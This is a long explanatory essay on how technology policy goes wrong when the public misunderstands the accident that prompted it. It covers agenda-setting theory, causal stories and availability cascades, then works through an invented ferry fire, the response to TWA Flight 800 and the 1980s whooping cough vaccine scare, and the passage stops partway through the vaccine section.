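# What happens to technology policy when its triggering incident is publicly misunderstood

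## How accidents change policy, and what it means to misunderstand one

Governments often write new rules for a technology after the public sees it harm people or come close to doing so, as when a reactor overheats, an aircraft crashes, or an intruder gets into a computer system. Within days, journalists and politicians have settled on an explanation, and legislators begin to propose safeguards while investigators are still collecting evidence. Political scientists have studied this sequence since the 1980s, mainly to explain why some problems reach a government's agenda and others never do. Their work is also relevant to the narrower question of what happens to the rules when the public explanation of the accident is wrong.

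The popular account of an incident is the explanation that dominates news coverage and political speech while legislators are proposing rules. The technical account is the one that investigators with access to the evidence eventually reach, including whatever they could not settle. When the two disagree, the resulting law sometimes fails to address what went wrong. But legislators can also pass a sensible rule for a mistaken reason, or a useless one even when they know all the facts, because many factors besides the explanation affect which rule passes.

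### Problems, proposals and politics

The best-known model of that process comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people working on health and transport policy. Kingdon started from the 1972 "garbage can" model, an unflattering picture of organisations as collections of, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Signé, 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). He reorganised this model into three streams that run side by side, largely independent of one another.

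In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix. They may notice it through statistics such as a rising crime rate, complaints about an existing programme, or a disaster. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and revise, often for years. Those that last tend to be technically workable, affordable and consistent with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, party strength, lobbying and what politicians take to be the national mood.

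A policy window is the short period in which a problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a rule can pass. Somebody still has to join the three, and Kingdon gave this role to policy entrepreneurs, people or groups who promote a particular proposal and use a window to get it adopted. They put time, energy, reputation and sometimes money into it, according to the definition that *Understanding political priority development for public health issues in Turkey* applies to campaigns on tobacco and road safety.

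The measure adopted after an accident is often a ready-made proposal, one that someone drafted or advocated before the incident and then presented as the answer to it. Such proposals have an advantage because writing a new one may take longer than the opportunity to act lasts. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) gives the USA Patriot Act as a model case, since many of the provisions that Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had been on the wish list of the American right for years. A ready-made proposal can still be correct. Engineers who have warned for a decade about a faulty valve will also have a draft ready when the valve fails. But because nobody derived the proposal from the incident, the fit between them needs to be checked. Advocates usually just assert it. As Birkland observes, they argue that their measure would have prevented the event or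 reduced its harm, which is a causal claim that evidence can show to be false.

Everyone involved knows the window is short. Groups that want change hurry to attach their proposals to the event, while groups that prefer the existing rules need only slow things down until attention fades and the drawbacks of action become plain. Delay also gives investigators time to finish, but by then legislators may have lost interest, and an accurate report may come too late to influence a bill.

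Kingdon's model concentrates on how issues reach the agenda and doesn't explain why many of them never become law. Later scholars therefore split the policy window into an agenda window, in which a problem meets a proposal, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal passes. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) lists a shortage of empirical research and inconsistent use of the key concepts among the prominent criticisms. The model is more useful for deciding what to look for in a case (who had a proposal ready, and who stood to gain from haste) than for predicting what a legislature will do.

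### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for disasters, policymakers' personal experiences, and even symbols that suddenly catch on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed the term to disasters. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, and that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The actual or possible harm is concentrated in a particular place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time (quoted in full in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues' *During Disaster*, 2021).

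The requirement of concentration explains why aviation produces focusing events far more readily than road traffic, although flying is safer. A plane crash kills many people in one place at once, while deaths from car accidents are spread across many places and times. The clause about future harm means that near misses also count, since they create a foreseeable risk of serious harm without causing it. It also matters a great deal for misunderstanding that officials and the public learn of the event at the same time. Officials who have watched a problem grow for months have had time to form a view of its causes, but after a sudden event they may know little more than the public does, and the first plausible explanation may go unchallenged.

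Birkland used the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get, and some disasters get little. A crisis can also get attention without being a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not fit the definition, since experts had expected a pandemic and this one unfolded over a long period across the whole world. Competition for attention also changes over time. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and found a significant decline in public interest during and after it. Search volume is a rough measure, and six storms per period is a small sample, but the result fits the general point that an event's severity does not determine its political effect.

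### From event to symbol

In his early work, Birkland assumed a fairly mechanical sequence. After a disaster, officials have to respond, so they examine the event and discover where policy failed. Debate narrows to a few plausible explanations, and reform addresses the real problem. If this were right, public misunderstanding would be temporary, because the response to the event would tend to correct it.

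In the 2019 paper, Birkland calls this theory at best incomplete. He says its main error was to treat more attention and information-seeking as if they meant less ambiguity. More information does not necessarily settle what an event means, and an event may reveal little that is new, because specialists in fields where accidents recur often already know about the failure. Large events instead become symbols, and each group in the debate gives them the meaning that best serves its aims.

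Birkland also hypothesizes that explanations and proposals multiply in the first days after an event, and that the range of proposals then shrinks, chiefly because many aren't feasible. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets, while Congress confined itself to tougher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention, which were among the few things it had the power and the votes to enact. Nothing in this process requires anyone to compare the surviving proposals with the evidence about causes. Birkland's hypotheses deserve some caution, because the paper is a conference draft that illustrates them with cases from his earlier research without testing them. They still carry some weight because he is arguing against his own theory.

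One of his remarks suggests that clearer facts do not always help. Compromise needs some ambiguity, because people with different aims can vote for the same bill only if each can interpret the event in their own way. If its meaning were beyond dispute, defenders of the existing rules might resist change more firmly. Passing a law also does not show that anyone has learned from the event. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many such laws only give more money to existing programmes, with no review of whether those programmes work.

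### Causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone used the term "causal story" for an account of who or what caused a harm, which also implies who should fix it. She argued in 1989 that a misfortune becomes a public problem only once people believe that human action caused it and can remedy it.

*Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of an open textbook on public administration, describes Stone's four types of causal story. In an accidental story, the harm comes from fate, weather or bad luck, and nobody is at fault. An intentional story has a culprit who knowingly did harm, such as a cigarette manufacturer that kept selling after it had evidence of the danger. In an inadvertent story, the harm is an unforeseen side effect of a well-meant policy. In a mechanical story, people or machines do what others have designed, programmed or trained them to do, so attention shifts from the immediate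 actor to those others. The story people accept largely determines which remedies they find reasonable. People who accept the intentional story want punishment, but would more likely ask for a redesign if persuaded that the harm was inadvertent.

The chapter's example of a mechanical cause is the false warning of an incoming missile that the state of Hawaii sent its residents in 2018. Human error directly caused the message, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it. Both explanations can be true because they cover different parts of the event, but people who hear only one will want either better training or new software, depending on which they hear.

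A popular causal story makes some remedies easier to defend, but governments may still choose others. *Measles, Media and Memory* follows American newspaper coverage of measles after the vaccine arrived. Journalists first treated the disease as an accident of nature, later as the inadvertent result of ignorance and budget cuts, and finally as the work of people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had associated stories that blame deliberate action with conservatives, yet as coverage shifted toward such stories, vaccination policy became more liberal, with a larger federal role.

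### How a mistaken account spreads

Stone's types describe the stories but don't explain how millions of people come to accept the same one. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) offer a mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. This habit combines with social influence to produce an availability cascade, in which each person who voices a belief makes it easier for the next person to recall and therefore more plausible.

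In their example, Ames seems to believe that an abandoned waste dump is dangerous. Barr would otherwise have had serious doubts, but believes it because Ames seems to. Cotton would have dismissed the idea as silly, but accepts it because two people now take it seriously. Douglas sees three alarmed acquaintances and accepts the claim without further thought, and Entin reasons that so many friends cannot all be wrong. All five now believe the dump is dangerous, but their only evidence is whatever Ames had at the start, if any.

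Kuran and Sunstein add a second force, the wish to keep a good reputation, which can lead people to profess beliefs they don't hold. Suppose Cotton was never persuaded and went along only to avoid seeming stupid or callous. Douglas can't see this and counts Cotton as a third independent witness, so Cotton's feigned belief produces a real one in Douglas. As the number of apparent believers grows, doubters have to explain themselves at length while believers don't, and some doubters fall silent. Officials are especially exposed to this pressure because none of them wants to be known as soft on a danger to children. An official who privately thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still express concern to avoid blame later.

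A cascade can start only if most people lack reliable information of their own and differ in how readily they are persuaded. They nearly always lack such information when the question is why a reactor overheated or how an intruder got into a network. If a crash frightens millions of people separately and at the same moment, that is a mass reaction, which becomes a cascade only when some people take others' alarm as evidence of danger. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for actors who set out to start a cascade. These actors promote a perception of the danger, while policy entrepreneurs promote a proposal, though one organisation can easily do both.

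Beliefs that spread this way can be fragile because they are based on so little information. A credible technical report might overturn one quickly. It is harder to get people to withdraw a claim they have repeated in public, because doing so puts their reputations at risk.

True beliefs also spread through cascades, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object that Sunstein's work on risk overlooks the role regulation plays in endorsing contested cultural visions. If they are right, some people hold to a popular account of an accident because it fits their view of how society should work, and better information will not change their minds much.

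Legislators do not simply adopt the public's beliefs. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of attention to AI on social media and in Congress. Overall, public attention led policymakers' attention, but the effect held only for discussion of AI's economic side. Public discussion of AI's ethics had no such influence, even though policymakers paid increasing attention to ethics over the period.

### Four ways to misunderstand an incident

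Saying that the public "got an accident wrong" may mean any of four things, each with different consequences. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fire on a car ferry kills nine passengers. A phone video shows an electric scooter burning on the car deck, and by the next morning the country is talking about scooter batteries. Investigators later establish that the fire started in the engine room, before the scooter burned, when a worn fitting sprayed fuel onto a hot, unshielded exhaust pipe. A smoke detector that should have given early warning had failed, and smoke reached the passenger lounge through a fire door that the crew had wedged open.

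People who blame the battery are wrong about the cause, which is the simplest kind of misunderstanding and usually the first that comes to mind.

Suppose the public accepts that fuel leaked but blames the engineer who was on watch, when in fact the ferry company had twice postponed replacing the fitting. The public has identified the cause correctly but is wrong about who was responsible, or at least has only part of the answer. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* describes a habit of mind that encourages this mistake. People tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that finding one guilty party reduces the guilt of everybody else. But more than one party can be fully responsible. If two assassins independently shoot the mayor, and either bullet would have killed her, each is fully responsible. People also pick out striking causes and overlook background conditions,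 blaming a fire on the lightning that started it and never on the oxygen. Politicians have their own reasons not to correct these mistakes. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that their main motive is to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and lists scapegoating and passing the buck among the resulting strategies. Claiming that nobody could have foreseen the event also deflects blame, by attributing the event to chance instead of people.

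The public can also misjudge the size of the harm. The nine deaths are real, but a viewer who has watched the video forty times may conclude that ferries are far more dangerous than they are. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, writes that the availability heuristic can make some risks stand out whatever their actual magnitude. The opposite mistake is also possible, and Kuran and Sunstein cite research in which people underestimated deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma, which get little publicity. A rule based on a misjudged harm may address the right problem and still cost far too much or do far too little.

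The last error is to generalise from correct facts to the wrong class of events. Everyone may agree about the fitting, the exhaust and the door, but legislators then impose new duties on every vessel with an engine, although only six ferries from one shipyard have that fitting. Or they regulate the six ferries and overlook several hundred fishing boats that have it too. This error is more likely when events fall close together, because two accidents in a month look like a trend whether or not they share a cause. It is also more likely when an event has become a symbol in Birkland's sense. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill could stand for an inattentive crew, lax regulation of tankers, or a nation's appetite for petroleum, and each reading puts the spill in a different class with a different remedy.

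### Which link does the safeguard act on?

A rule is misdirected if its supporters cite an incident to justify it, but its safeguards would not have prevented, detected or limited that incident or others with the same causes. To test a rule, an analyst first lists the causal links in the technical account of the incident, from the earliest relevant condition to the final harm, including the points at which someone might have noticed or contained the trouble. The analyst then checks which of those links, if any, each safeguard acts on.

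For the ferry, the links are the worn fitting, the unshielded pipe, the dead detector and the open door. Suppose legislators are considering four measures.

| Proposed safeguard | Effect on the actual fire | Effect if a battery had been the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on electric scooters aboard | None | Prevents it |
| Shields over hot engine pipes | Prevents it | None |
| Monthly tests of every smoke detector | Earlier warning | Earlier warning |
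| Fire doors that close by themselves | Keeps smoke out of the lounge | Keeps smoke out of the lounge |

The scooter ban is misdirected, but the detector tests and the doors would have helped under either explanation. A legislature that wrongly believed the battery story could still have chosen the right safeguards. Since a single bill can contain both misdirected and useful measures, one should judge each measure separately.

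None of this shows whether a rule is good on other grounds. Scooter batteries do catch fire, and a ban might be worth having because of fires on other ships. The pipe shields act on the right link in the causal chain, but they could still be a poor use of money if they are very expensive and such leaks almost never happen. A rule is misdirected if its justification fails, but whether to keep it depends on its cost and its other effects.

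The test is only as reliable as the technical account, so where investigators left a question open, the verdict on some safeguards has to stay open too. It also requires deciding which accidents count as "others with the same causes". The public may have been wrong about this, so it is safer to decide before looking at the rule. Some measures, such as a new agency or a duty to report faults, don't act directly on any single link. Assessing them requires asking what somebody would have done differently because of them, and by when.

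### What the wrong cause costs

A popular account of an accident can change which rule is chosen, and some rules reduce risk much more than others. Suppose that a national ferry fleet would have 100 fires over the next ten years, 80 caused by leaking fuel and 20 by batteries. If a cause accounts for a share *s* of all fires, and a rule prevents a fraction *e* of the fires from that cause, the total falls by *s* × *e*. Halving the battery fires therefore cuts the total by 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, while halving the fuel fires cuts it by 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Even a rule that prevented every battery fire would cut the total by only 20%, half as much as a rule that halved the fuel fires.

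After the fatal fire and the video, legislators come to believe that the shares are reversed, with batteries causing 80% of fires. They make the same calculation and expect the battery rule to cut risk by 40% and the fuel rule by 10%. If they can pass only one rule, they choose the battery rule. Their reasoning is sound, but because they have the shares wrong, the fleet has 90 fires over the decade when it could have had 60 under the fuel rule.

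The size of the loss depends on assumptions that differ from case to case. If both rules can pass while the window is open, risk falls by 50% and no safety is lost because of the mistaken account. If the battery rule cost less than a quarter as much as the fuel rule, it would prevent more fires per pound spent, and there would be a decent case for it despite the poor reasoning behind it.

The sum is also valid only if every fire has a single cause. Many disasters happen only when several things go wrong together, as the deaths on the invented ferry did. The probability of such a disaster is the product of the probabilities of each failure, given the ones before it, so halving any one of these while the others stay the same halves the probability of the disaster. It then matters much less whether legislators have found the "main" cause, provided they act on one of the necessary failures. A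 mistaken account does the most harm when a hazard has separate causes and the public has fixed on a minor one.

Correcting the choice from experience may take a long time. In a fleet that averages ten fires a year, the annual count typically varies by about three in either direction by chance. The battery rule lowers the expected number to nine. Supporters can call a year with six fires a success, opponents can point to a year with twelve, and it would take decades of records to show that the rule had prevented one fire a year when four had been promised.

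## TWA Flight 800: a fuel tank explosion answered as a bombing

On the evening of July 17, 1996, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 800, a Boeing 747, left New York for Paris about an hour late. Part of the delay came from a routine precaution against bombs. Staff had pulled a bag because they suspected its owner was not on the plane, but the passenger turned out to be aboard. Twelve minutes after take-off, the aircraft exploded and fell into the Atlantic off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board.

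Many people concluded within days that terrorists had destroyed TWA Flight 800. Congress voted hundreds of millions of dollars for aviation security while investigators were still recovering and examining the wreckage. The investigators later found that fuel vapour had exploded in a hot, almost empty tank. American regulators did not order airlines to deal with that vapour on existing aircraft until 2008.

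### Why a bomb seemed likely

The suspicion was reasonable. In December 1988 a suitcase bomb had destroyed another American 747, Pan Am Flight 103, over Lockerbie, Scotland, and Birkland remarks that the crash of TWA 800 looked similar. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave further reasons in its final report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000). The United States was hosting the Olympics that summer, the flight was international, and the aircraft had broken up without warning. About a third of the witnesses who reported an explosion had seen a streak of light rising towards where a fireball then appeared, which suggested a missile. One radar station had also recorded unexplained tracks nearby.

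While the NTSB investigated, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) examined wreckage for signs of a crime, and its laboratory found traces of explosives on three pieces. Two of the substances, RDX and PETN, are ingredients of plastic explosive. People who believed a bomb had caused the crash could therefore point to physical evidence, whereas people in an availability cascade rely mostly on one another's alarm.

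The traces had innocent explanations, though none has been proved. Five weeks before the crash, a police officer had hidden explosive samples around the same aircraft to train a sniffer dog, and one was cracked. The NTSB did not think this exercise settled the matter, though people often cite it as the explanation. In experiments by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, such residue disappeared after two days in seawater, and the three pieces had very probably been submerged for longer. The NTSB thought it quite possible that military ships, vehicles and boots had contaminated the pieces during or after the recovery.

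Investigators ruled out a bomb or missile because the damage did not match either one. They had recovered about 95% of the fuselage and found none of the pitting or cratering that high explosives leave in metal. No gap in the wreckage was large enough to hide such damage, and the victims' injuries did not fit a bomb either. The radar tracks were probably reflections of ordinary aircraft elsewhere. The FBI announced on November 18, 1997 that it had found no terrorism, according to Plane & Pilot's *What Caused TWA Flight 800 To Explode Mid-Air?*. Most of the policy response had come 9 to 16 months earlier.

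### What the White House and Congress did

President Clinton announced a commission under Vice President Al Gore eight days after the crash. Its broad brief included air traffic control and safety regulation, and the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida that May had also prompted it. The two disasters accounted for most of the 380 deaths on large US airlines in 1996, the highest total in 11 years, according to *Aviation Safety and Security* (1997), testimony by GAO, Congress's auditors. But because of TWA 800, Clinton told the commission to take up security first and to report within 45 days with a plan for deploying new explosives detectors, so he had chosen part of the remedy before the members began work.

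The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) records how quickly the government acted. The commission delivered 20 security recommendations on September 9, 1996, and in October Congress appropriated over $400 million for detection equipment and other security measures. The FAA ordered 54 advanced explosives detection systems and began training 114 new dog teams. The Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act, also passed in October, required the FAA and the FBI to jointly assess the threats to each high-risk airport at least every three years. In February 1997 the commission added that airlines should positively identify every passenger before boarding. It also asked the Defense Department to convene, within 90 days, a task force on missile attacks against airliners.

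The FAA and Northwest Airlines were already developing an automated passenger screening program that used information in airline databases to separate a large, low-risk majority of passengers from a small minority who deserved more attention. The commission endorsed the idea, and the program became the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System, or CAPPS. The commissioners saw it as a stopgap until explosives detectors were reliable and fully deployed.

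Gore's aviation safety commission did not simply assume that a bomb had brought down the plane. Its members included the heads of both the FBI and the NTSB, and it recommended studying the missile threat whether or not a missile had hit Flight 800. The crash made new security measures urgent, but the case for them rested partly on other events. Government Executive's *Aviation Safety Steps* (1996) reported that when Gore announced a $300 million request for bomb detection machinery that September, he also cited plans by the World Trade Center bombers to attack aircraft and continuing trouble with Iraq.

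### What exploded

The centre wing tank of a 747 lies inside the fuselage, between the wings. On Flight 800 it held only about 50 gallons of fuel. The air conditioning units sit directly beneath the tank, in places about two inches away, and two of the three had been running for about two and a half hours while the plane waited at the gate. Their heat evaporated some of the fuel, and the vapour mixed with the air in the tank.

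To learn whether that mixture could explode, the NTSB flew another 747 a year later under conditions as close to those of the accident flight as it could arrange. The air and vapour in the tank reached 101 to 127 degrees Fahrenheit. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology found that, at the altitude of the accident, such vapour could ignite at temperatures as low as 96.4 degrees. Their laboratory explosions raised the pressure by 39 to 52 pounds per square inch, while Boeing calculated that one of the beams dividing the tank would fail at 20 to 25.

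The wreckage matched this account. The pieces that fell first came from in and around the tank. Investigators worked out from the marks on them that this beam had broken at its upper end, swung forward and struck the tank's front wall. The escaping pressure then forced the structure downward until cracks spread into the fuselage skin and a large section of the belly tore away.

The NTSB could not establish for certain what ignited the vapour. It judged the most likely source to be a short circuit outside the tank that sent excessive voltage in through the fuel gauge wiring. It also found that design decisions had contributed to the explosion. Engineers and regulators had relied entirely on keeping ignition sources out of fuel tanks, and they had approved an aircraft with heat sources under a tank and no way to keep the vapour from becoming flammable.

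Explosives detectors, sniffer dogs, identity checks and passenger profiling could not have prevented a fuel tank explosion, so they were misdirected as responses to TWA 800. This is true even though the source of the spark is uncertain. That uncertainty matters only to the choice between engineering remedies. Better protection for the gauge wiring would have prevented the accident only if the spark had come through that wiring, while keeping flammable vapour out of the tank would have prevented it wherever the spark came from.

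### Twelve years to a rule on vapour

On December 13, 1996, nearly four years before its final report, the NTSB urged the FAA to stop airliners from flying with explosive mixtures in their fuel tanks. It suggested insulation or inerting, which means filling the empty space in a tank with nitrogen so that nothing can burn. This idea, too, predated the crash. The military used inerting on large transport aircraft, and Birkland notes that early designs of the 747 had included some consideration of it. The FAA had begun research on a system in a DC-9 in 1969 and judged that the costs outweighed the benefits. In 1971, after a crash in New Haven, Connecticut, in which 27 people survived the impact and then died in the fire, the NTSB asked for devices to prevent fuel fires and explosions.

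The FAA replied in February 1997 that the NTSB was asking for a major change in design philosophy. Regulators had always presumed that tank vapour was flammable and had concentrated on eliminating sparks. The agency invited public comments, received 976 pages of them, and in January 1998 set up a working group drawn largely from industry bodies. Six months later the group reported that centre tanks with air conditioning units beneath them were flammable for about 30% of operating time, against about 7% for wing tanks. It called 7% a worthwhile goal for all tanks but concluded that refitting existing aircraft was not yet feasible. Either on-board inerting or filling the tanks with foam would cost at least $20 billion over ten years, and ventilating the hot space under the tanks would cost $3.5 billion.

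A consumer group's representative dissented. He called important cost findings unsupported and apparently flawed, and he objected that, by the working group's own analysis, leaving the existing fleet alone would cause the equivalent of three TWA 800 disasters in ten years. Three such disasters would kill 690 people. If inerting saved them all for $20 billion, it would cost about $29 million per life. Ventilation, if it worked perfectly, would cost about $5 million per life. The Department of Transportation then valued a prevented death at a little under $3 million. On these estimates, an agency that understood the accident perfectly could still have declined to order a refit, so the decision depended heavily on whether the estimates were right. By May 2000 the FAA thought that pumping nitrogen into tanks on the ground would cost significantly less than the working group had said, and would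 cut the share of operating time when tanks were flammable to about 2%.

Cheap measures stalled too, so expense does not explain the whole delay. In warm weather, parked aircraft could take cooled air from airport equipment and leave their own air-conditioning units off. The FAA estimated that this would reduce the share of operating time when tank vapour was flammable from 35% (its revision of the 30% figure) to 25%. An explosion needs both flammable vapour and a spark, so if sparks are equally likely at any time, the change would cut the risk by more than a quarter. Boeing recommended it to airlines in May 2000, but nobody required it. By then the NTSB had formally classed the FAA's response on flammable vapour as unacceptable.

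The FAA acted faster to prevent sparks, which suited its established approach. In September 1998 it ordered operators of older 747s to shield the fuel gauge wiring and separate it from other circuits. Its broader rule of May 2001, Special Federal Aviation Regulation 88, made manufacturers re-examine their fuel systems for possible ignition sources and required new maintenance programmes. A companion amendment limited flammable vapour, but only in new designs.

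FAA engineers later showed that inerting did not need to remove as much oxygen as military practice had suggested, which allowed lighter and cheaper equipment. In July 2008 the agency finally set flammability limits for many passenger aircraft already in service, and manufacturers generally met them with nitrogen systems. Airlines had about nine years to complete the work.

The bombing theory may have contributed to the delay. If the public had blamed a fuel tank in August 1996, Congress might have put some of its $400 million into inerting, and the FAA would have had to defend its caution under public scrutiny. But the agency objected on engineering and cost grounds, and it had raised the cost objection long before 1996. It also kept its position for years after the FBI had dismissed terrorism. The dispute over costs and the commitment to an old design principle explain more of the twelve-year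 delay than the public's mistake does.

### Whether the security measures met a real threat

Defenders of the 1996 measures can reply that terrorists were trying to destroy airliners whatever had happened to TWA 800. Jane Garvey, who headed the FAA in 2001, made a related argument to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into that year's September 11 attacks. She testified that everyone in aviation security had to direct limited resources at priority threats, identified from history and current intelligence. Lockerbie was good evidence of such a threat, so the defenders are right that explosives detectors could be worth buying even though TWA 800 was not bombed.

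It is weaker for passenger screening, which faced a severe test when terrorists next attacked American airliners. *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, says CAPPS selected eight of the 19 hijackers. An airline agent at Dulles airport selected two more, brothers he found suspicious, one of whom had no photo identification. (*Without Precedent*, by the inquiry's chairman and vice chairman, Kean and Hamilton, puts the CAPPS number at nine.) So more than half of the hijackers were flagged, but all of them were allowed to board. Selection affected only their checked luggage, which the airlines screened for explosives or held off the plane until the owner was aboard.

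Matching bags to passengers made sense against the Lockerbie method, in which the bomber puts a suitcase on the plane but doesn't board, because it stops an attacker who wants to stay alive. Gore's commission had considered requiring a match for every passenger but backed away from it, according to Aviation Week's *Gore Commission Weighs In On User Funding, Backs Off On Baggage Matching*. The FAA then took the commission to mean matching only for passengers selected by computer or at random, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999). CAPPS thus became a way to ration luggage checks, and only people who checked a bag could be selected. Selected passengers had once also had their hand luggage screened more closely, but the FAA dropped this mainly because of worries about discrimination and delays, as the 9/11 Commission's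 *Counterterrorism Evolves* explains.

Bag matching checks that passengers who checked bags have boarded, so a hijacker who plans to die on the plane passes it. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 3* therefore set aside checked baggage screening as "not relevant to the 9/11 plot".

Searching the flagged men might not have stopped them, because security rules did not then forbid knives with blades under four inches. Two of the selected hijackers at Dulles each triggered two metal detectors, and screeners checked them with hand wands and let them through without finding out what had set off the alarms. An expert who watched the video for the 9/11 Commission called the screeners' work "marginal at best". Selecting ten of the 19 hijackers does not show that the system was accurate, because accuracy also depends on how many harmless passengers it selected.

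Gore's commission deserves only part of the blame for the narrow focus on luggage. Farmer points out in *The Ground Truth* that it had urged the government to prepare for emerging threats as well as for explosives in checked bags. The focus owed more to Lockerbie, an attack whose cause officials had understood correctly, than to the mistake about TWA 800. Officials had assumed that the next attack would use the same method as Lockerbie, and the loss of a second 747 seemed to confirm this during the months when they were choosing the new measures.

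## The whooping cough vaccine scare and the 1986 US vaccine injury law

On April 19, 1982, the Washington television station WRC-TV broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary by the reporter Lea Thompson. Its subject was the routine childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), now usually abbreviated DTP. According to Discover's *Why Americans Fear They're Playing Vaccine Roulette*, the film showed children with seizures, withered limbs and developmental delays to the sound of a beating heart. The film blamed the pertussis part of the vaccine for permanent brain damage.

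The film worked much like a focusing event, such as a crash or explosion, because it showed viewers in the capital, in one evening, injuries that had happened one at a time in separate families. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and American doctors changed to a different pertussis vaccine during the 1990s. In 2006, researchers tested a small group of patients with supposed vaccine damage and found that most had a genetic disorder.

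### From a broadcast to a shortage

Three parents who believed that DTP had damaged their children, Barbara Loe Fisher, Kathi Williams and Jeff Schwartz, saw the film and founded Dissatisfied Parents Together. Eighteen days after the broadcast, Senator Paula Hawkins of Florida called a congressional hearing. According to the archive of IRE, an association of investigative journalists, ABC's national program *20/20* reported in February 1985 that the existing vaccine was unsafe and was causing deaths and injuries.

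Lawsuits put more pressure on Congress than the film did. Families filed nine product-liability suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

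By then, legislators could support a new law without deciding whether the parents were right that the vaccine had injured their children. Families of any children it had injured needed compensation, which was slow and expensive to win in court, and the lawsuits could leave the country without a manufacturer even if the vaccine had injured no one.

### What doctors believed at the time

The film was closer to medical opinion at the time than its later reputation suggests. Edward Mortimer, a physician quoted in Medtech Insight, recalled that for many years he and most other doctors had accepted brain damage from the vaccine as "a price to pay" for controlling whooping cough.

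A similar scare had begun in Britain in the 1970s, after a doctor talked about the vaccine's dangers in a broadcast. The share of British children vaccinated against whooping cough fell from 80% to 31% by 1978, according to the journalist Deer in *DTP, DPT vaccine*. Reported cases rose from about 12,000 in 1974 to nearly 67,000 in 1978, and 36 infants died in an epidemic towards the end of the decade. Whooping cough peaks every three to five years anyway, so comparing two single years probably overstates the scare's effect.

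The National Childhood Encephalopathy Study became the main evidence on the question. (Encephalopathy is disease or injury that disturbs the working of the brain.) From 1976 to 1979, researchers identified about 1,000 children in hospital with serious neurological illness and matched them with control children. Only 35 of the sick children had received the pertussis vaccine in the week before their symptoms began, but this was more than the comparison with the controls would predict. The researchers estimated one acute case for every 110,000 injections and one case of lasting damage for every 310,000, according to Gavi's *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*.

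The British government's vaccine advisers accepted the second figure as the best available. Hansard (1988), the official record of debates, shows that the health minister Edwina Currie was asked in Parliament that year what criticisms her department had received. She replied that the main one, from Professor Gordon Stewart, was that the estimate was too low. So when the film came out, a large and careful study supported its claim that the vaccine sometimes caused permanent damage.

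The same study gave much less support to the idea that children might be safer without the vaccine. At one case per 310,000 injections, the five doses an American child received meant lasting damage to about one child in 62,000. *Pertussis Epidemic* (Winter, Glaser and colleagues, 2014) reports that before there was a vaccine, whooping cough killed about 1.5 of every 1,000 American infants, or about 93 in 62,000. Better hospital care would have saved some of those infants by 1982, but the difference between the two risks is very large. Viewers who concluded that the vaccine was more dangerous than the disease had misjudged the size of the harm, even if they were right that the vaccine caused it.

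### How the technical account changed

Severe epilepsy often begins in infancy, when children also receive most of their vaccines, so some first seizures will follow an injection by chance. Suppose that 1,000 infants develop epilepsy in their first year of life, that their first seizures occur at random times during that year, and that each infant receives three vaccine injections in the same period. The three days after each injection add up to nine days out of 365, so about 25 of the infants will have their first seizure within three days after an injection. To their families, it will look as though the vaccine harmed a healthy child.

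Critics of the vaccine theory thought that doctors had made the same mistake. The paediatrician James Cherry reviewed a re-examination of the British data and three large controlled studies, and wrote that they gave no evidence that the vaccine caused permanent neurological illness. In a passage that Gavi quotes, he blamed "the failure of observers to separate sequences from consequences". Mortimer also changed his mind and concluded that the syndrome either did not exist or was too rare to measure.

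But it is hard to rule out such a rare harm by counting cases. An American pilot study found no statistically significant increase in serious acute neurological illness after vaccination, but its investigators warned that it had limited power to detect one. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended against a larger study, mainly because it did not think one was feasible, according to the National Research Council's *DPT Vaccine and Chronic Nervous System Dysfunction* (1994). The institute was still considering the question in 1994, after the British researchers had gone back a decade later and traced most of their subjects.

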